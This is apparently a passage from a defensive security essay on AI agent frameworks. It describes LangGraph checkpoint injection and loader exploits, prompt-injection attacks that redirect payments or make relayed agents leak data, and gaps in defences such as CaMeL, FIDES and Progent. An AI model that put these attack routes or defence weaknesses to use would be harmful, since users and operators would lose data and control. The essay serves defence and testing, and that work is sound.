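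In this chain, the attacker sends a filter to the application, the database returns the false row, and the loader runs the attacker's code. No model takes part, so defences against prompt injection don't stop the attack. A model would be involved only if the application gave it a tool for searching saved states and let it choose the field names.

A deployment is vulnerable only if the team hosts LangGraph itself, uses the SQLite or Redis checkpointer, and lets users of the application control the filter. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. According to Check Point, self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so an attacker may not need an account if the team puts the server on an open network without adding authentication.

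The Redis checkpointer also inserted field names directly into its queries (CVE-2026-27022). Check Point describes the whole chain as exploitable with either store, but Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite and describes the Redis flaw as the same kind of injection. The case for code execution through Redis is weaker because the last step depends on using SQL to return a made-up row, but teams should still install the Redis fix.

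Porat found a related weakness in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers, which inserted numbers such as the maximum number of results directly into SQL queries. The code declared these arguments as integers, but Python does not enforce type declarations at runtime, so text could reach the query. LangChain now passes these values as query parameters.

The official ratings understate the severity of the two flaws combined. The Hacker News (2026) gives the SQLite injection a score of 7.3, and GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), which contains LangGraph's advisory on the loader, rates that flaw as moderate. The advisory assumes that an attacker must already be able to change records in the database, and it reports no known practical attack on existing deployments. Porat's chain needs no such access, because the false row exists only in the query's results. LangChain had fixed the SQLite injection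 three months before it published the advisory, so the assumption was reasonable for updated systems but wrong for any still running the old checkpointer.

### A repaired loader that still accepts unlisted types

Upgrading LangGraph adds an allowlist of types to the loader, but by default the loader still rebuilds types that are not on the list and only logs a warning. To block those types, the developer has to set the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true or pass an explicit list.

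In strict mode, LangGraph builds most of the list of allowed types itself, combining a small built-in set, such as dates and unique identifiers, with the types that the application declares for its state. But a checkpointer that does not support the feature may skip the list with a warning, and a custom loading function can bypass it. A team can check its configuration by saving an object of a harmless, unlisted type and confirming that the loader refuses to rebuild it.

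Switching to JSON would not have been enough either, unless the loader returned only data. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) reported that LangGraph's loader could also rebuild Python objects from JSON, and that an attacker able to alter saved states might run code this way. JSON has no objects of its own beyond dictionaries and lists, but LangGraph's developers had added type names to it, as in the arrival date example.

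| Flaw | Package | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664) | `langchain-core` | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| Older functions and faulty check (CVE-2026-44843) | `langchain-core` | 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
| SQLite field names (CVE-2025-67644) | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` | 3.0.1 |
| Redis field names (CVE-2026-27022) | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` | 1.0.2 |
| MessagePack loading (CVE-2026-28277) | `langgraph` and `langgraph-checkpoint` | 1.0.10 and 4.0.1 |
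| JSON loading | `langgraph-checkpoint` | 4.1.1 |

### Check Point's findings at Black Hat

Porat and Tal presented these flaws, along with others, at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework* (Callahan, 2026) reports eleven vulnerabilities in six frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit. Tal reports 21 findings and 12 CVEs in the interview with Claroty. Those totals probably cover the researchers' wider project, which also included Cloudflare's system for running model-written code.

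The most serious of the eleven, in Callahan's account, was in Microsoft's Agent Framework. Like LangGraph, it saves checkpoints that a user can rewind a session to. An attacker could use prompt injection to plant content that the framework ran when another user rewound a session, giving the attacker a command shell on the server. Unlike the LangGraph chain, this attack involves a model, but the model only has to pass the content along.

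Microsoft paid a $10,000 bounty and fixed the flaw before the framework's general release. According to Tal, it redesigned how the framework saves objects, whereas most of the other flaws needed only an added check or a corrected calculation. The flaw has no CVE, so a scanner that matches version numbers against public databases will not warn a team that still runs an early version.

These cases support Tal's choice to study the frameworks themselves. A flaw in how a framework saves its state can affect every application that uses the feature, while a flaw in one company's email tool affects the agents that use it. These cases don't show how often attackers exploit such flaws, and LangGraph's advisories report no known attacks on either of its loaders.

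### Saving and loading state safely

The simplest protection is to save only plain data and let the application's own code build any objects it needs. For the arrival date, the record contains the text "2026-12-24", and the developer's code converts it to a date. The record can still contain a wrong date, but it cannot change which function runs.

Some states are too varied for this, so their loader needs an allowlist of exact types. Approving whole packages is too broad, as the class that sent web requests showed. Each listed type's constructor also needs review, because the loader will run it with arguments that an attacker may have written.

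A team can also sign its saved states. The server computes a tag from each record with a secret key, using a standard function called HMAC, and stores the tag beside the record:

tag = HMAC(key, user, conversation, step, data)

Before loading a record, the server computes the tag again and rejects the record if the result differs from the stored tag. Someone who can write to the database but lacks the key can't produce a valid tag. The tag covers the user and conversation as well as the data, so copying a valid record into another person's history also fails. An old record's tag stays valid, so someone with write access could still restore an earlier state of the same conversation.

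The travel company's loader combines these measures:

```
function load_state(row, session):
    if row.user != session.user: reject
    expected = hmac(KEY, encode(row.user, row.conversation,
                                row.step, row.data))
    if not same_tag(row.tag, expected): reject

    data = parse_json(row.data)          # returns plain data only
    if keys(data) != {"arrival", "note"}: reject
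    if data.arrival is not a string: reject
    if data.note is not a string: reject
    return State(to_date(data.arrival), data.note)
```

The code must check the tag before any step that could rebuild an object. `encode` must also keep the fields distinct, for example by writing each field's length before the field. If it joined them without any separation, user "ann1" with conversation "2" would produce the same text as user "ann" with conversation "12".

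A signature would have stopped the LangGraph chain but not LangGrinch. In LangGrinch, the framework itself saved the planted dictionary, so the server would have signed it like any other record.

| Protection | Planted marker, as in LangGrinch | False row, as in LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data only | The marker stays data | No code runs, but the injected query can still read other records |
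| Allowlist of exact types | Only listed types can be built | The loader refuses to call arbitrary functions |
| Signed state | No protection | The loader rejects the row |
| Separation by user | Other users do not load the planted record | No protection for the server process |
| No secrets in state or environment | Less to steal | Less to steal |

Separation by user has to cover every operation on saved state, including rewinding and searching. It limits who loads a planted record, but it can't contain code already running in a shared process. Row-level database rules also don't apply to a fabricated row that was never in a table.

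Keeping secrets out of saved state helps when someone reads the store, and Check Point recommends keeping them out of prompts and logs too. This alone would not have protected the secrets in LangGrinch, because they were in the environment of the process that loaded the record. A team with old, untrusted records to convert can load them once in a sandbox with no network access or secrets, save the results as plain data, and then remove the old loader.

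## Limiting what a successful injection can reach

Suppose the travel company gives its accounts staff an agent with a tool called `pay(account, amount)`. An employee asks it to pay a €1,200 invoice from a hotel, Canal House, and the agent finds the account number in an email. If a thief wrote that email, the money goes to the thief. Every protection at the sink works correctly but still allows the payment, because the account number has the right format, the amount is within the limit, and no program parses either value as code.

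To catch a well-formed call in which an injection has chosen the wrong value, the agent has to keep track of what the user asked for and where each value came from. A stricter check on the call would not help because, as with the planted search for Lyon, `pay("ACCT-2002", 1200)` has the same form whether the account belongs to Canal House or the thief. Database permissions don't help either when an employee may see every customer's orders and an injected instruction picks the wrong customer.

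### Separating the planner from the reader

In an ordinary agent, the model that reads untrusted text, such as an email, also chooses the next tool call. Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, from 2023, splits this work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL turns this pattern into a working system, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*. The planner writes its whole plan in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. For the invoice, it might write:

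```
email   = find_email(sender="Canal House", subject="invoice")
account = reader("Find the account number", email)
pay(account=account, amount=1200)
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs this plan, calls the tools and stores each result in a variable. The planner never receives the contents of `email` or `account`. If the email includes an instruction to forward the company's messages, the agent doesn't follow it, because the plan has no step that sends email.

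This property, called control-flow integrity, prevents untrusted data from adding steps, but the data can still affect which of the planner's branches runs. If the plan pays overdue invoices today and others on Friday, an invoice's sender can choose the payment day. The sender can also supply a false account number. CaMeL therefore records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a short Python function called a policy checks the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

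An agent that must plan before seeing any data cannot complete some tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks with five models. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent could not add a step when a result showed that the task needed one.

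They also found a weakness in delegation between CaMeL agents, because the receiving agent treats the message as its user's request. In their demonstration, a coordinating agent summarized database records containing a planted instruction and put the summary in its message to a second agent. The second agent's planner read the instruction as part of the request, and the agent emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

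Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never in 4,745 attempts with multi-CaMeL. The tests used no data policies, so they measure only the separation of planning from reading. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, which suggests that the benchmark's attacks are now too weak to distinguish between the best models.

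### Labels that follow the data

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose its next step after seeing results, but labels every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several inputs is untrusted if any input is, and only people allowed to read every input may read it.

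The second label can prevent leaks even without an attack. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his emails. Priya has sent him unreleased sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

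A model's output may depend on anything in its input, so a single untrusted email would make every later tool call untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a labeled variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable, which inherits the label. The model can also read a variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy. The policy for a messaging tool, for instance, might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text.

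Some tasks depend on what an email contains, such as creating a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no, and a policy may let the agent act on that answer. An attacker could make the answer wrong but couldn't use a single yes or no to pass on a new instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with the policies on. They had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The last result therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a developer has to choose labels without knowing where the attacks will be.

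The checks also blocked much legitimate work. Across AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with policies. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

### The account number in the email

Suppose the travel company adopts a rule that `pay` accepts only a trusted account number and a trusted amount. CaMeLoT includes the same rule for its payment tool. In the plan for the Canal House invoice, the labels develop as follows:

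| Step | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Canal House, €1,200 | Trusted, because the employee typed it |
| `find_email` returns the email | The whole message | Untrusted, because anyone can write to the inbox |
| The reader finds the account number | ACCT-2002 | Untrusted, inherited from the email |
| The agent calls `pay` | ACCT-2002 and €1,200 | Untrusted account, trusted amount: refused |

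The protection works even if nobody recognises the email as a forgery. Reformatting the number or copying it into a summary doesn't help the thief, because each new value inherits the label.

CaMeLoT can reject this plan before the agent opens the email. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take and checks whether any of them leads to a payment with an untrusted account. If one does, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of that path, and the planner can try again. It treats every loop as able to run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

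Suppose the email is genuine and Canal House has changed banks. The new account number appears only in the email, so it has the same label and the agent refuses the payment. FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason. They ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An agent may also need to follow outside documentation, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. The company can't relax the rule for honest emails without also letting forged ones through, because both have the same origin.

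The `pay` tool can take a supplier's name and look up the account number in the company's records, so that routine invoices need no number from an email. When a supplier changes banks, an employee can phone the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the email, and then update the record. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents that operate a screen. Its method accepts a restricted answer only after checking it against trusted evidence.

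The rule fails if the employee copies the number from the email into the request, because these designs trust whatever the user types.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the calls an agent may make during each task. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model turns the user's request into a policy, a list of rules specifying the permitted tools and arguments. Progent's code then blocks any call that matches no rule. Organisations can add fixed rules that the model's policy can't override.

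As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes to the policy. Progent compares the old and new versions with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It applies the new policy automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, and any other change needs approval.

In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. This change needs approval. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. If a recent email contains an instruction to forward the inbox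 to a stranger, the model may propose allowing `send_email`, but an approver can refuse because this would expand the policy.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark, with little loss of completed tasks. These tests approved every expansion automatically, so the reductions came from the model writing sensible policies, not from the solver's guarantee.

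Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested whether other models can do this. They ran Progent, CaMeL and their own design, CapLite, on AgentDojo with 15 openly available models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
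| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent relies on a policy written by the agent's own model, and CaMeL relies on a program written by the agent's own model. A bad policy can let an attack through, whereas a bad program usually fails to run, which happened in 68% of one model's tasks. With Progent, the attack success rate within the Qwen3 family rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models followed injected instructions more readily and the policies they wrote did not compensate for this.

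CapLite's code derives its rules from the tool schemas. The model has to commit to every call that changes something before it reads any results. Each argument that determines whom or what such a call affects must match a value in the user's request, so CapLite would refuse ACCT-2002 as well. It doesn't restrict free text, such as the body of a message. It also can't loop over records or choose a step based on what it finds, which partly explains why it completed so few tasks. CapLite's developers ran this comparison, mostly on small models. CaMeL probably reduces task completion less with stronger models, as the results of Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest.

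### Gaps in the guarantees

| Design | Guarantee | What can still go wrong | Requests it tends to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan | False values that no policy checks; the choice between planned branches | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds |
| FIDES | A call runs only if its labels satisfy the tool's policy | Missing or wrong labels; secrets that someone can infer from the order of calls | Following instructions in an outside document |
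| Progent | The set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval | Harmful calls within the policy; poor policies; mistaken approvals | Calls that the policy did not anticipate |

Software can also fall short of its design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) model these defences mathematically in *The LLMbda Calculus* and, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an influence that passes through a branch. Suppose a plan sets `pay_today` to false, then changes it to true if an email says the invoice is overdue. If the email doesn't say so, `pay_today` stays false and keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the email.

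Labels can also disappear when an agent saves a document in one session and retrieves it in another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool for reconstructing such paths from logs. On the paper's benchmark, NeuroTaint scored 0.93 out of 1 for detecting flows of untrusted data, while FIDES scored 0.52. The benchmark favours NeuroTaint because it was built around the kinds of flow the tool looks for. NeuroTaint also runs only after the agent has acted.

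They also report that FIDES misses cases where a web page changes which tool the agent calls. This doesn't match the design Costa and colleagues describe, where reading the page makes every later call untrusted. The criticism about memory is fairer. A connector that stores labelled data should store the labels with it.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label gets no protection and no warning. Treating such data as untrusted by default would be safer, and Microsoft is considering that change. Microsoft has also built prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and for MCP servers, which can label their results.

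If the model reads untrusted text directly, the rest of the run is normally labelled untrusted too, which researchers call "label creep". *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers reducing it by dividing work between isolated contexts or by removing labels under controlled conditions. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced a tool call. With one small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. A policy using its labels still stopped all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%.

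### Whose authority the agent uses

Many agents connect to other systems through a service account, a single login that serves every user. The account needs enough access for the most senior user, so an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a junior employee's email can act with the finance director's permissions.

With delegated authority, each user signs in and grants the agent a token, a credential that identifies the user and lists what the agent may do for them. The agent can take only actions that the user is allowed to take and has granted to it. For example, an accounts clerk could let the agent read invoices but not pay them. The connector should keep the token, like other secrets, out of the model's input.

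Like a credential inside a sandbox, the token should expire within minutes and work with only one service. A short lifetime doesn't stop an injected instruction from acting while the token is valid, so the permissions matter more than the expiry time. Overnight jobs have no user present to sign in, so each needs its own account, limited to that job.

A team can also extend a sandbox's allowlist of network destinations to the whole agent, which limits where stolen data can go. *The Framing Gap* (2026) notes that this also blocks legitimate traffic to unlisted sites. It can't stop the agent from emailing data to a thief, because the agent connects to the company's own mail server. Links in the agent's answer need the same limits, because a link's address can carry data to another server. Microsoft suggests treating links to unlisted sites as public channels.

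The network is a better place for these limits than each tool's code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to text and could be made to fetch internal pages (CVE-2025-5276). A contributor added a check for private addresses, but a user later pointed out that the check had the same weaknesses as the project it was based on.

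### A local service without authentication

Connections between programs on the same computer don't pass through a firewall at the edge of the network. In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack on AutoGen Studio that used such a connection. AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building agents with Microsoft's AutoGen framework, had a service that started MCP servers and accepted connections on localhost, the name a computer uses for itself.

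The attack combined three errors. The service relied on a check that connections came from a local origin. The application's login check skipped the service's address because the developers expected the service to do its own check, but they never added one. The service took the command for starting an MCP server from the connection request and ran it without checking it against a list of permitted programs.

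If a browsing agent on the same computer opened a hostile page, the page's script could connect to the service and run any command under the developer's account, even if the model never chose a dangerous tool.

Microsoft says the script passed the origin check because the agent's browser was on the same machine. Browsers normally report the website a page came from, so this doesn't fully explain how the script passed. The check was weak in any case, because a program other than a browser can claim any origin. Only authentication, such as a secret the caller must present, would have shown that the caller was entitled to use the service.

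The flaw affected only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main branch before the fix, because Microsoft never included the vulnerable service in a release on PyPI, the standard source of Python packages. The repaired version applies the normal login check to the service and keeps the start-up command on the server, where a connection request can't replace it. Microsoft also advises running a browsing agent under a different account, or in a container or virtual machine, so that it doesn't share the developer's identity.

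### When to ask a person

A person may know things that the agent's rules can't establish, such as whether Canal House has really changed banks. In Progent's tests, no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so reviewers had few decisions to make.

Approval is much less effective if the agent asks about every action. Suppose an employee sees 200 requests a day and one a month is malicious. Over 20 working days, that is one malicious request in 4,000, and the employee will probably be approving requests by habit long before it arrives. Microsoft warns that routine approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance". Shi, He and colleagues add that a user who approves the wrong expansion can undo Progent's protection.

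Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. `pay("ACCT-2002", 1200)` doesn't show who owns the account, and few employees could spot a missing condition in a long database query. The application should describe the effect and the origin of each important value:

"Pay €1,200 to ACCT-2002. This number came from an email. The account on file for Canal House is ACCT-1001."

The application's code has to write the approval request, because an injected instruction could make the model write a reassuring one. For a query that deletes orders, the code can count the affected rows and show whose orders they are. After approval, the connector must run exactly the call described in the request, and ask again if any argument changes.

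Microsoft's prototype policies can allow a call, refuse it or send it to a person for approval. Human review makes sense when the reviewer can find out something the program can't, such as whether a supplier has changed its bank account. A call that would send a stored password to an outside address should be refused, since no employee has a good reason to approve it.

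## Testing connectors and checking that a repair works

The travel company has replaced its Python filter with a filter object that the connector checks and translates into SQL. To check whether the new code is safe, a tester can write a hostile filter by hand and pass it straight to the connector, as though a model had produced it. The tester can instead plant text in a chat message or hotel description and see whether a live model produces the hostile filter.

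### Replaying output or using a live model

A replayed test gives the connector the same text every time, so the result changes only when the code does. It takes milliseconds, incurs no model fees and can run after every change. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, used this method to check repairs of flaws that attackers exploit through a model. They replaced the model with fixed hostile outputs to test whether the software handles such output safely, however an attacker obtains it.

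A live test shows whether an attacker can reach the flaw in the running application. The flaw may be unreachable because the developer never offered the vulnerable tool to the model, or because an earlier check blocks the call. A team needs live tests to decide how urgent a repair is and to find attacks that combine several tools. The connector may still be vulnerable if the live attack fails, because models often remove the harmful parts of hostile arguments.

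*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes two vulnerable MCP servers whose flaws were hidden during testing because the model changed the test input. One server's `git` tool pasted a file path into a shell command. The model called the right tool, but it kept escaping the quotation marks in the path or substituting an ordinary file name, so the testing program needed eight rounds of rewriting to trigger the flaw. On the other server, the model replaced a malformed project number with a valid one.

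In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tried a plain hostile input five times against each of 100 flaws they had already confirmed, using agents that ran on GPT-5.1. They triggered the flaws in 91 of 500 attempts (18.2%). For flaws that run shell commands, the rate was 10%. If attempts at such a flaw were independent, a tester would have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it in five attempts and would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering it. When Wu and colleagues varied the inputs, the overall rate rose to 88.6%.

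The low rate for plain inputs therefore reflects the model's caution, which may not carry over to the next model or hold against a more patient attacker. Developers should use a replayed test to judge whether a repair works, even if the original live attack has stopped working.

### Taint analysis with a model in the path

Taint analysis automates the tracing that a reviewer does by hand. The analyser marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and passes the mark to every value the program computes from it. A sanitiser, a function that makes data safe for a particular sink, removes the mark. If tainted data reaches a sink, the analyser reports the path. Static analysers trace the data by reading the code, and dynamic ones follow the values while the program runs.

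A simplified version of Semantic Kernel's old filter shows where the ordinary method breaks:

```
text   = user_message()
reply  = model("Find the city in: " + text)
filter = "lambda x: x.city == '" + reply.city + "'"
eval(filter)
```

The mark passes from `text` to the prompt and stops at `model`. The analyser has no code to follow there, since the call usually goes to a provider's server and no line of the program copies the user's text into the reply. An analyser that treats the reply as unmarked misses the flaw.

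Assuming that every value inserted into a prompt carries through to the model's output causes false alarms. For example, a reply restricted to "yes" or "no" can't carry an attacker's text into a filter. Cheng (2026) classified how inserted values affect the output and found that four categories account for nearly all the cases where the value does not carry through. Excluding these cases reduced the code an analyst had to examine by a fairly small amount, an average of 15% in the files that contained them.

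For a connector, it is simpler to treat every model reply as a new untrusted source, whatever went into the prompt. General-purpose analysers don't do this by default. Zhang and colleagues report in *AGENT AUDIT* that Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL do not recognise model output as a source of taint. Psalm, an analyser for PHP, has a rule called *TaintedLlmPrompt* that warns when user input reaches a prompt. The rule treats the prompt as the sink, so the trace ends before the model's reply, which is what a connector developer needs to check.

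Agent Audit marks model replies and the arguments of tool functions as tainted. On its developers' own benchmark, it found 40 of 42 flaws with six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 and Bandit 11 with no false alarms. The comparison overstates Agent Audit's advantage for connectors, because 22 of the 42 flaws were exposed credentials or unsafe MCP settings, which code analysers don't usually look for.

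Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it can miss a value that one function receives and another executes. It may also suppress a real flaw because the code contains a weak check. A finding in a tool function starts with a confidence of 0.90, which the analyser multiplies by 0.20 if the code appears to sanitise the value. This gives 0.18, below the 0.30 needed for the finding to appear. Python's type check, `isinstance()`, counts as sanitising, but the hostile city name in the Semantic Kernel case was a valid string and would pass a check for one. Reviewers should therefore read the suppressed findings for any tool that reaches an interpreter.

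### Tools that search for flaws

LLMSmith (2024) was an early tool for finding remote code execution in applications built on language models. Wu and colleagues class it with methods that try to trigger one unsafe tool call directly. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFuzz, which uses fuzzing, the practice of running a program on many automatically varied inputs. AgentFuzz finds chains of function calls that lead to a sink, then has a model write and revise prompts that might reach it. The work has led to 23 CVEs.

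*TaintP2X*, by contrast, analyzes code without running the agent, tracing model-generated values to sensitive operations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities and fixed five of them. A static tool can examine code that is hard to run, but someone still has to determine whether each path is exploitable.

VIPER-MCP combines the two approaches. It uses CodeQL, with extra rules for MCP, to find paths from a tool's arguments to dangerous functions, and identifies which tool contains each path. A model then writes prompts for a live agent and revises them using records of what reaches the dangerous functions. Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 new vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVEs by the time of publication. Scans averaged about 15 minutes per server.

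In a separate test, VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on 130 safe servers and missed 10 of 130 vulnerable ones. Its true miss rate is probably higher, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%. The missed flaws were of types it does not model, such as SQL injection and code injection, which are the main dangers for a search filter. A clean result from VIPER-MCP is therefore very weak evidence that a filter connector is safe.

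Test results also depend on the model that writes the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini writing and scoring the prompts, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, depending on which model ran the agent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5.4-mini, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws on at most two servers, because Haiku refused to write the prompts. A tester who sees no successful attacks should check that the testing tool attempted some.

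### Flaws that appear only when tools combine

A value can pass through several tools before it does harm. An agent might search the web for a patch, download a file, save it and run it, and each call would look reasonable for the task. ChainFuzzer searches for such sequences by starting at a tool with a dangerous function and working backwards to the tools that could pass values to it. It then rewrites a prompt until the agent follows the whole sequence five times in a row, before adding hostile input.

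Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. In a manual check of 200 proposed sequences, 183 were correct at every step. The 365 vulnerabilities all end in one of 199 tools with a dangerous function, so several may end in the same tool, and one repair there could fix all of those.

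AgentLens maps an agent's components, suspected weaknesses and existing defences, then has a model write conversations of up to five turns that follow a path through the map. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 44 confirmed vulnerabilities in five coding agents, and 12 of the vulnerabilities have CVEs. The tool also found 15 of 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw without a false alarm. Without the map, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found none of the 20 in one attempt and two in each of two others.

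Lv and colleagues also compared three tools on the same two agents:

| Agent | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

AgentFuzz identified 171 call chains in Aider that led to 44 sinks, but none of its 30 opening prompts reached a sink. AgentFuzz tests one prompt at a time, whereas many of Aider's operations depend on earlier turns. AgentLens's developers ran this comparison and may have configured their own tool better, but AgentFuzz's result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that most flaws need several steps.

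### When reaching a sink is a vulnerability

The tools' totals are hard to compare because each project counted something different:

| Tool | Sample | Confirmed vulnerabilities | What the researchers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintP2X | 75 repositories | 7 | Confirmation by the software's developers |
| VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories | 106 | A visible harmful effect, produced through a live agent |
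| ChainFuzzer | 20 applications | 365 | Hostile input at the sink, and for most types a visible effect |
| AgentLens | 5 coding agents | 44 | A security violation during a run, which experts then reviewed |
| AgentSecGraph | 67 repositories | 1, with 1 pending | A reproduction, and evidence that existing protections do not prevent harm |

VIPER-MCP also excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands, while ChainFuzzer's example of the downloaded patch ends in such a tool. Some of AgentLens's findings are debatable too. In one, Aider requests an internal web address from a planted file, but only after the user agrees to fetch it. Lv and colleagues reasonably object that the confirmation doesn't check where the address leads, though another team might still consider the user's consent a sufficient guard.

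*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) gives the strongest evidence for caution in interpreting static-analysis findings. Its static tool, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories. It found evidence that an outside value could influence the operation in 41% of cases, and signs of a protective check in 13%. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One met the criteria for a vulnerability, one was awaiting a decision, and the other 20 didn't qualify because of existing protections or the conditions of use. The 22 cases were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all 23,866 operations is dangerous.

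A team can use such tools to decide where to look, then judge each alert by examining the check that runs before the sink. If an allowlist protects a command, for example, the team should test values on and off the list before dismissing the alert. The team should also add a permanent test for each working guard, because a later code change could remove the guard.

### How many flaws need a model

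Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components of AI systems. Five researchers read the records and kept the 116 relevant to software built around language models. In 75 of these, an attacker could exploit the flaw without a model, for instance by sending a bad file path through an ordinary web request. Exploiting the other 41 required a model to produce something or choose an action. The dataset is called LiLCVE, after "LLM-in-the-loop".

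Only 41 of the records (1.4%) describe the kind of flaw that sets agents apart, and ordinary security testing is still necessary for the rest. The 41 may be an undercount because the researchers excluded cases with too little evidence. Of these, 20 involved generated code or expressions, and seven involved generated queries. Twenty-one of the 41 (51.2%) had critical CVSS scores.

The paper gives conflicting figures for how this compares with other software. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for other flaws in LLM software and 30.3 points higher than for conventional software. In the body, the differences are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The critical share is higher in both versions, but the size of the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

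### Patches that pass only half the tests

Ma and colleagues then tested whether AI coding agents could repair the flaws. They paired five agents with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2-Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.5. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every attack in a set of security tests and passed a set of function tests, which check that legitimate uses still work.

The researchers kept a security test only if its attack succeeded on the vulnerable version and failed on the official repair, and a function test only if both versions passed it. They tested each flaw with several variants of its attack, so a patch that recognised one particular string would not be enough.

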